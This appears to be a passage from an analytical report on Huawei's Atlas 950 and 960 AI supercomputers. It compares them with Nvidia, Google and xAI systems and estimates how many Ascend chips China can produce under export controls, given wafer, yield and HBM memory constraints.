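Huawei now specifies weaker chips for the Atlas 950 than it had planned. With them, a full SuperPoD would have 7.5 EFLOPS, 13.8 PB/s of link bandwidth and, counting terabytes as Huawei did, only 768 TB of memory. A full SuperCluster would have about 482 EFLOPS.

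These figures are also theoretical peaks, and Xu forecast a smaller gain in actual training. He expected the Atlas 950 to process 4.91 million tokens per second, 17 times as many as the Atlas 900 A3, but it has 21 times as many chips, so each new chip would train about 20% more slowly than a 910C. The comparison is rough because Xu did not name the model or the number format, but it suggests that the improvement in training comes from the number of chips.

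### Nvidia, Google and xAI

Xu compared the Atlas 950, which fills 160 cabinets, with a single Nvidia NVL144 cabinet. The Atlas 950 has 114 times as many packaged chips (Xu counted Nvidia's dies instead) but only 6.7 times the computing power, which a customer could match with seven NVL144 cabinets. Xu also claimed a 62-fold advantage in link bandwidth, but this too comes from having more chips. Per packaged chip, Nvidia's links are about 1.8 times as fast. However, seven Nvidia cabinets would lack a single fast network and shared memory across all their chips.

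Xu gave no figure for power. If each chip uses 600 watts, like the Atlas 350 card, the NPUs in a full Atlas 950 need 4.9 megawatts before cooling and networking. To use as much power per unit of compute, an NVL144 would have to draw more than 700 kilowatts, several times what Nvidia's cabinets used in 2025.

The Atlas 950 was also unlikely to be the world's most powerful SuperPoD, despite Xu's claim, if Google's systems are counted. Google links its own AI chips (TPUs) into large systems with shared memory. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) lists Ironwood, the 2025 generation, at 4.6 PFLOPS per chip in FP8 and 1.77 PB of shared memory per system. At 192 GB per chip, that works out to about 9,200 chips and 42 EFLOPS, which is five times the Atlas 950's figure and more than Huawei planned for the Atlas 960.

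Xu compared the SuperCluster with Colossus, the cluster of Elon Musk's xAI, and promised 2.5 times as many processors and 1.3 times the computing power. This implies that Colossus had about 210,000 chips and 400 EFLOPS. A full Atlas 950 SuperCluster would have beaten that, but not the clusters of late 2026. In FP4, fewer than 78,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips would match the full SuperCluster, and xAI's newer site, Colossus 2, is far larger than that. The 256,000-chip cluster that Huawei says it is now building would have at most 256 EFLOPS, less than the old Colossus.

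### What Huawei has delivered

Customers can buy an Atlas 950 in many sizes. The basic unit is a cabinet of 64 chips and the maximum is 8,192 chips, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* (2026).

The machine shown in Shanghai in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the maximum. *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布* (董, 2026) reported 1 EFLOPS in FP8, a round-trip latency of 3 µs and 256 TB of memory in a single address space. The 1,024 NPUs could not hold that much memory even at 144 GB each, so the figure probably includes memory attached to the CPUs. The machine is too small for the 2,048-chip group in Liao's training example.

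In September 2025, Huawei said it would expand its cloud supernodes from 384 chips to 8,192 (Huawei, 2025). Huawei Cloud's Ascend 950 service opened abroad on schedule, but TechNode reported that its clusters had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the promised size.

China Telecom's Shanghai cluster is no larger. The data centre in Shantou stands beside a landing station for undersea cables and serves foreign customers. ServerNews put its cost at 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million, but did not give its size. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 per chip, that would buy 7,500 chips with nothing left for the building or the network, so Shantou almost certainly does not have a full SuperPoD either.

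Larger installations are reportedly under way or planned. Huawei said on 17 September that an Atlas 950 SuperCluster with 256,000 chips was "already being deployed". It did not name the customer or the site, or say how many chips were running. Even when complete, the cluster will be half the size of the one Xu promised for the fourth quarter. ServerNews also cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, enough to fill almost 20 SuperPoDs.

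There is no public evidence that a full 8,192-chip SuperPoD was running by early December 2026. One may exist inside the 256,000-chip project, but every working Atlas 950 with a published size has 1,024 chips or fewer. Published research on Ascend training has also continued to use the older machines. *SLAI T-Rex* (July 2026) describes further training of DeepSeek's V4 models on a CloudMatrix384, and *HyperParallel-FSDP* (September 2026) reports experiments run only on an Atlas 900 A3.

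At Huawei Connect 2026, David Wang said that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend supernodes in total and that the 950 supernodes had begun commercial use at scale (杨, 2026, *2026华为全联接大会：昇腾960芯片提前研发就绪*). The 1,000 therefore covers all generations. 董 took them all to be 950s, and TechNode's first report attributed them to the 910C, but 杨 gives Wang's statement more fully.

Most of them must be 910C machines. Yicai put the number of 384-chip supernodes in commercial use at more than 750 in July 2026. At most about 250 could therefore be Atlas 950s, and probably far fewer, since the 910C machines were still selling. A thousand Atlas 950s with 1,024 chips each would also need over a million chips, more than the 812,000 AI chips of all kinds that Huawei shipped in 2025.

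### The Atlas 960

In 2025, Xu promised that the Atlas 960 would have up to 15,488 chips, but the machine Wang presented in September 2026 has up to 4,096. Huawei (2026) calls it the Atlas 960E in English and lists its performance as 8 EFLOPS in FP8 and 16 in FP4. It would match the planned computing power of a full Atlas 950 with half as many chips, but provide only about a quarter of what Xu promised for the Atlas 960.

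Its main innovation is near-packaged optics. In most data centres, the parts that turn electrical signals into light sit in modules plugged into the edge of the equipment. The signals first have to cross the circuit board through copper, which weakens them and uses power. Near-packaged optics shortens this path by placing the optical parts beside the chip package. Huawei's version, Hi-ONE, carries 7.2 terabits per second and has its own light source.

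Huawei says 5,500 Hi-ONE units replace 48,000 ordinary 800-gigabit-per-second modules. The total capacities nearly match, at 39,600 and 38,400 terabits per second, so TechNode's figure of 40,000 modules is probably a mistake. The change saves more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per NPU. Huawei also expects the system to run twice as long between faults and to be available 99.8% of the time, which allows for about 17 hours of downtime a year. Plug-in modules are easier to replace, so the benefit of switching depends heavily on how rarely the Hi-ONE units fail.

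According to 董, an air-cooled version will go on sale in the third quarter of 2027 and a liquid-cooled one in the fourth. Huawei describes the 4,096-chip machine as fully liquid-cooled, so it is probably the later version. Xu originally promised the Atlas 960 for the fourth quarter too, so customers who want the largest system will have to wait as long as before, even though Huawei has brought the 960DT chip forward by nine months.

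Huawei does not seem to have cancelled the 15,488-chip version, but it no longer gives a date for it. Architects' Tech Alliance mentioned clusters of that size in connection with the May update to UnifiedBus, before Huawei presented the smaller machine. The "E" in the new name may mean that a larger Atlas 960 is still to come, but Huawei did not mention one in its September announcements.

Huawei has kept the goal of a million-chip cluster. DoNews' *华为发布全球首个采用NPO的超节点* describes a two-layer network that can join up to 512,000 chips, and a more elaborate arrangement that can reach a million. A million chips would take about 244 of the new SuperPoDs, compared with 65 of the original design. A training group of 2,048 chips would still fit inside a new SuperPoD, but larger groups would send more of their traffic over the slower network between SuperPoDs.

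## Whether enough chips can be made under export controls

Huawei's plans call for half a million chips in one cluster and, later, a million. How many chips it can build depends on the supply of wafers, the discs of silicon that a factory processes, and on how many good dies each wafer yields:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many chips Huawei can finish. If it can get enough HBM for only 300,000 chips, it can finish only 300,000, however many dies it has.

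### Wafers and yield

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes the dies that Huawei designs. Without EUV machines, it has to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) ones, which need several exposures to print the finest lines. The extra exposures slow production, raise costs and add chances for error. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best production process, N+3, at 113 million transistors per mm². That is half the density of the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to stay about the same until 2030.

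In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these figures conservative and concluded that wafers would no longer limit Ascend production. China could still import some ASML machines good enough for 7 nm chips, and Huawei was equipping its own factories. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, the fourth most of any company in the world.

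In September 2026, a reporter asked Huawei executive Richard Yu how the company divides advanced chips between phones and AI. Yu replied that China's advanced capacity could not keep up with demand, though there was enough for current phone shipments, according to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). Other companies want the same wafers. SMIC would have to take capacity from other customers to meet Cambricon's target, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. The shortage Yu described may mean that the forecast by Patel and colleagues was too optimistic, or that only part of the capacity they counted suits the Ascend 950, which needs the N+3 process.

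Yield falls steeply as dies get larger. If defects are randomly distributed, yield = e^(−area × defect density). Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70% yield, which implies about 0.26 defects per cm². At that rate, 35% of the Ascend 950's 400 mm² dies would work, but only 18% of the 910C's 665 mm² dies. A standard 300 mm wafer fits about 143 of the smaller dies or 80 of the larger, so it would produce 50 working dies for the 950 or 14 for the 910C. The 70% is an assumption, and the real figures may be better because Huawei can also sell dies with some faulty cores.

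This arithmetic is relevant to a disagreement about the 950. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that the 950 has less total processing power than the 910C, and suggested that SMIC might be struggling to make good chips in volume. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to get more working ones. Both can be true, since smaller dies help most when the factory's yields are poor.

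### The foreign stockpile

Huawei's past shipments are a poor guide to what SMIC can make, because TSMC could have made all the dies for the chips shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimated that TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei. They also estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were two-die 910Cs. These chips need around 2 million dies, or perhaps 2.5 million allowing for losses in packaging.

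The teardown evidence fits this. The analysis firm TechInsights found TSMC dies in the 910C, along with an older type of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips*. A teardown covers only a few samples, so other 910Cs could contain SMIC dies. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make a large number of dies in 2025, but thought many would sit unused for lack of memory.

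Chinese companies had stockpiled memory too. The US announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but didn't require full compliance until the end of the month. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. They put China's total stock at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei and that the stock will run out in 2026.

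### Memory

Huawei has not said who makes HiBL 1.0 or HiZQ 2.0, the memory for the 950PR and 950DT respectively. The most likely supplier is CXMT, China's largest maker of memory chips. Epoch AI thinks that CXMT could supply the cheaper memory for the 950PR in large quantities, and that the 950DT uses HBM from CXMT, XMC (a smaller Chinese company) and smugglers. Huawei designs memory itself, but its designs still need a factory to make them. According to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026), Huawei will present an HBM design at a chip conference in February 2027.

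CXMT is expanding HBM production quickly from a small base. In Epoch AI's model, CXMT starts 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished Ascend, so most of the growth in 2026 will not reach customers until 2027. Huawei also has to share CXMT's HBM with Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers.

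The next-generation 960DT is due to have 288 GB of memory, three times as much as the 950DTs in Huawei's current machines, so Chinese HBM output would have to triple just to equip the same number of chips. According to a report by The Information, summarised in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find it themselves.

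US export rules for a packaged chip depend on its processor, not on the memory attached, and one smuggling route exploits this. Packaging firms outside China attach HBM to weak processors that nobody wants. Couriers carry the packages over the border from Hong Kong, and workshops in mainland China melt the solder and remove the memory. A Shenzhen broker said the price of one HBM3E unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. The 960DT's planned memory matches eight large HBM3E stacks, which would cost about $32,000 at that price. The report describing this route relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules.

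### Packaging and a worked example

The last step is to join the dies and memory in one package. China has decades of experience in packaging, but mounting two dies in each 910C proved difficult and contributed to shortages, according to SemiWiki. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages succeed.

The table applies these figures to one full Atlas 950 SuperCluster. Each 950DT has two dies and four HBM stacks.

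| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good dies per wafer | 143 × 35% | 50 |
| Finished chips per wafer | 50 ÷ 2 × 80% | 20 |
| Wafers needed | 524,288 ÷ 20 | about 26,000 |
| HBM stacks needed | 524,288 × 4 ÷ 80% | 2.6 million |

At 60,000 wafers a month, SMIC could supply the dies in about two weeks if it made nothing else. Even with a yield of 10%, it would need about a month and a half.

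The memory takes far longer to make. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in all of 2026. If all of them suited the 950DT and went to Huawei, they would be enough for 400,000 finished chips, or three quarters of a SuperCluster. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is lower, at 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with smuggled HBM.

The cluster Huawei is now building needs 256,000 of its 950DT chips, and DeepSeek reportedly wants at least 160,000. If these are separate projects, together they need at least 416,000 chips, almost 100,000 more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

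### The outside forecasts

Forecasters have used different methods. Patel and colleagues worked from factory capacity, yields and memory stocks. CFR took the top of the range of public estimates as its median case and doubled it for its high case. Epoch AI added up the chips that each source of memory could support. Bloomberg, citing people who knew Huawei's plans, reported in September 2025 that the company aimed for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including stock it already held (carried by Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*). The 910C and the 950 each use two dies, so that means about 800,000 chips, and reports that confuse dies with chips can be wrong by a factor of two.

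| Forecast | Published | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 | none given |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | under 1 million without more foreign HBM |
| Bloomberg | September 2025 | none given | about 800,000 |
| CFR, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| CFR, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million |
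| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Huawei shipped about 812,000 chips, almost exactly matching the 2025 forecast by Patel and colleagues. CFR's median forecast was half that, though the case it called very aggressive was accurate. The Commerce Department's forecast was a quarter of the total, but that number was for chips made in China and may have excluded those with TSMC dies.

There is no full count of 2026 output yet. Patel and colleagues expected output to fall if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM, which they estimated would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's later figure of 240,000 950DTs supports that estimate. But Huawei found ways around the limit. It still had foreign memory, smuggling continued, and it gave the 950PR a slower kind of memory that Patel and colleagues had considered unsuitable for leading models.

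Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites. The total includes 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs as well as the 950DTs. The domestic part of the estimate depends heavily on timing. Epoch AI says its assumptions about when CXMT's new capacity comes into use, and how long a wafer takes to become a chip, cut the 2026 figure to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

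Statements from Huawei suggest that 1.5 million may be too high. At a media round table in September 2026, Xu said that the volume of 950PRs on the market was not large and that SuperPoDs with the 950DT were still in testing. He expected volume supply at the end of the year or early in 2027 (母, 2026, *华为开创AI时代计算架构*). His remarks are hard to reconcile with 750,000 950PRs in 2026, unless most come late in the year. They also fit poorly with Wang's claim that month that 950 supernodes were already in commercial use at scale.

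Huawei's expected revenue, by contrast, makes well over a million chips plausible. The company expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Wu's Financial Times report *Sources*. At the prices sellers were asking at the start of the year, the 950PRs and 910Cs in Epoch AI's figures would alone bring in about $12.5 billion. This is a rough check, because large customers probably pay less. The comparison leaves little room for 950DTs, which is consistent with Xu's timetable.

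### How much computing this is

Sceptics and optimists disagree less about how many chips Huawei can make than about what to compare that number with. Epoch AI equates its estimate of 1.5 million Ascends to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026. CFR puts the share at under 3% in its median case. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei's output at less than 1% of its US competitors', but counts only 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips. CFR calculated that Huawei would produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027 even if it made a hundred times as many chips. These figures matter to the US policy debate, in which both CFR and Patel and colleagues argue for keeping or tightening the controls.

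Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, argued that Huawei is narrowing the effective gap with Nvidia through system design, by combining several dies in a chip, linking its racks optically and designing software and hardware together. The Straits Times (2026) quotes this view in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, but it also reports that limited production is keeping Huawei from meeting demand. Better system design gets more work out of each chip but doesn't relieve the memory shortage.

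Chinese customers who can't buy Nvidia's chips care about how much computing power Huawei adds to the Chinese market and whether it is enough, so Nvidia's worldwide output is also the wrong comparison for them.

### More demand than supply

Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand in 2026. In August, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that the 910C, an older chip, had sold out. In September, Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) described sharp price rises across the industry. Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months before. The 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, and the 910C from 90,000 to more than 110,000.

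Reuters' sources blamed the higher prices on the cost of HBM, which Chinese companies increasingly buy on the grey market at several times the normal price. The 950PR probably contains no true HBM, so its higher price suggests that other parts are scarce too. At the 950DT's new price of $37,000, Nvidia's B300 would offer almost twice as much memory speed per dollar. Epoch AI had estimated that the two chips were equal on this measure, but it assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT.

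Xu said at the round table that Huawei was supplying everything it could make, and urged its suppliers to expand faster. Huawei had sent very small quantities to a few countries, but he had no plans for a broad push abroad because it was far from meeting demand at home. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, presented this as a retreat, although customers abroad can still rent Ascend 950 computing from Huawei Cloud. Xu expected the global shortage of AI computing to last until about 2029, and possibly longer in China, according to 梁卡尔 (2026), in *华为轮值董事长*.

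Some of the unmet demand went to smaller Chinese suppliers. Reuters reported that Iluvatar CoreX had doubled its GPU shipments to ByteDance, to 100,000 in 2026, and had given up chips it had set aside for its own use.

### Huawei's share and Nvidia's absence

Xu also said that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, based on the data Huawei could collect. He gave no figures and acknowledged that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. 快科技's *昇腾成市场首选！华为AI加速器比英伟达更受欢迎* (2026) put Huawei's market share at 50%, up from 3% in 2022, and Nvidia's at 8%, down from 95%, but did not name the organisation that produced the figures.

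Xu is almost certainly right about legal sales. 虎嗅网 cites Nvidia's report for the quarter to July 2026, in which licensed H200 shipments to China brought in less than 1% of the company's $89 billion in data-centre revenue. That is under $890 million, while Huawei's forecast for the year averages about $3 billion a quarter. Neither figure includes smuggled Nvidia chips or those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

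Nvidia's share in China is low mainly because of trade rules. Contradictory demands from Beijing and Washington held up H200 shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Beijing told companies to keep Nvidia chips for their overseas operations, while Washington required them to use the chips only in China.

Huawei's market share can rise when Nvidia sells less, even if Huawei makes no more chips. In 2024, Nvidia sold about 1 million H20s in China, according to SemiWiki, and Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascends, a third of their combined total. If Nvidia had sold none, Huawei's share would have been 100% with the same output. Huawei's output has grown since then, by about 60% in 2025 alone, so its larger share reflects both real growth and the loss of a competitor.

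China may still have less computing power than it would if Nvidia were selling chips there. CFR considered a case in which Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026. Those chips would have more than three times the raw arithmetic capacity of all the AI chips Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make that year.

### LogicFolding and the tau law

Huawei's long-term plan is to get more performance from its existing factories. Its "tau law", or Tau Scaling, measures progress by tau, the time a system takes to move and process data, rather than by the industry's traditional measure of how small transistors are. If a chip spends half its time waiting for data, doubling its arithmetic speed would shorten a job by only a quarter, while removing the waits would halve it. UnifiedBus and the SuperPoDs aim to reduce waiting between chips, and LogicFolding aims to reduce it inside a chip.

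LogicFolding divides a circuit between two layers of silicon and joins them face to face through tiny copper pads. Signals can then travel a short distance between layers instead of along a long wire across the die. Huawei is trying it first in phone chips. For the 2026 model, Huawei reports 54% more transistors per mm² of chip area, 41% less power and a 13% higher clock speed. Epoch AI notes that the power saving and the speed gain come from different settings, so a phone does not get both at once.

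Folding a chip into two layers does not get more transistors out of a wafer. SMIC still has to print both layers, so a chip with twice the transistors needs twice the silicon. Folding also lowers the yield, because both layers have to work. If 70% of single layers work, as in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work. With layers the size of a 950 die and the same defect rate, one in eight would work. Testing the dies before bonding them avoids part of this loss, but bonding causes other failures. A large AI chip also produces far more heat than a phone chip.

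Epoch AI expects the first folded Ascend, the 990, in 2030. China can buy most of the bonding equipment because export controls largely do not cover it. Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process in 2031, which Epoch AI thinks will take three or more layers. The controls do cover some of the tools for making vertical connections between that many layers. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own, much denser dies in 2028.
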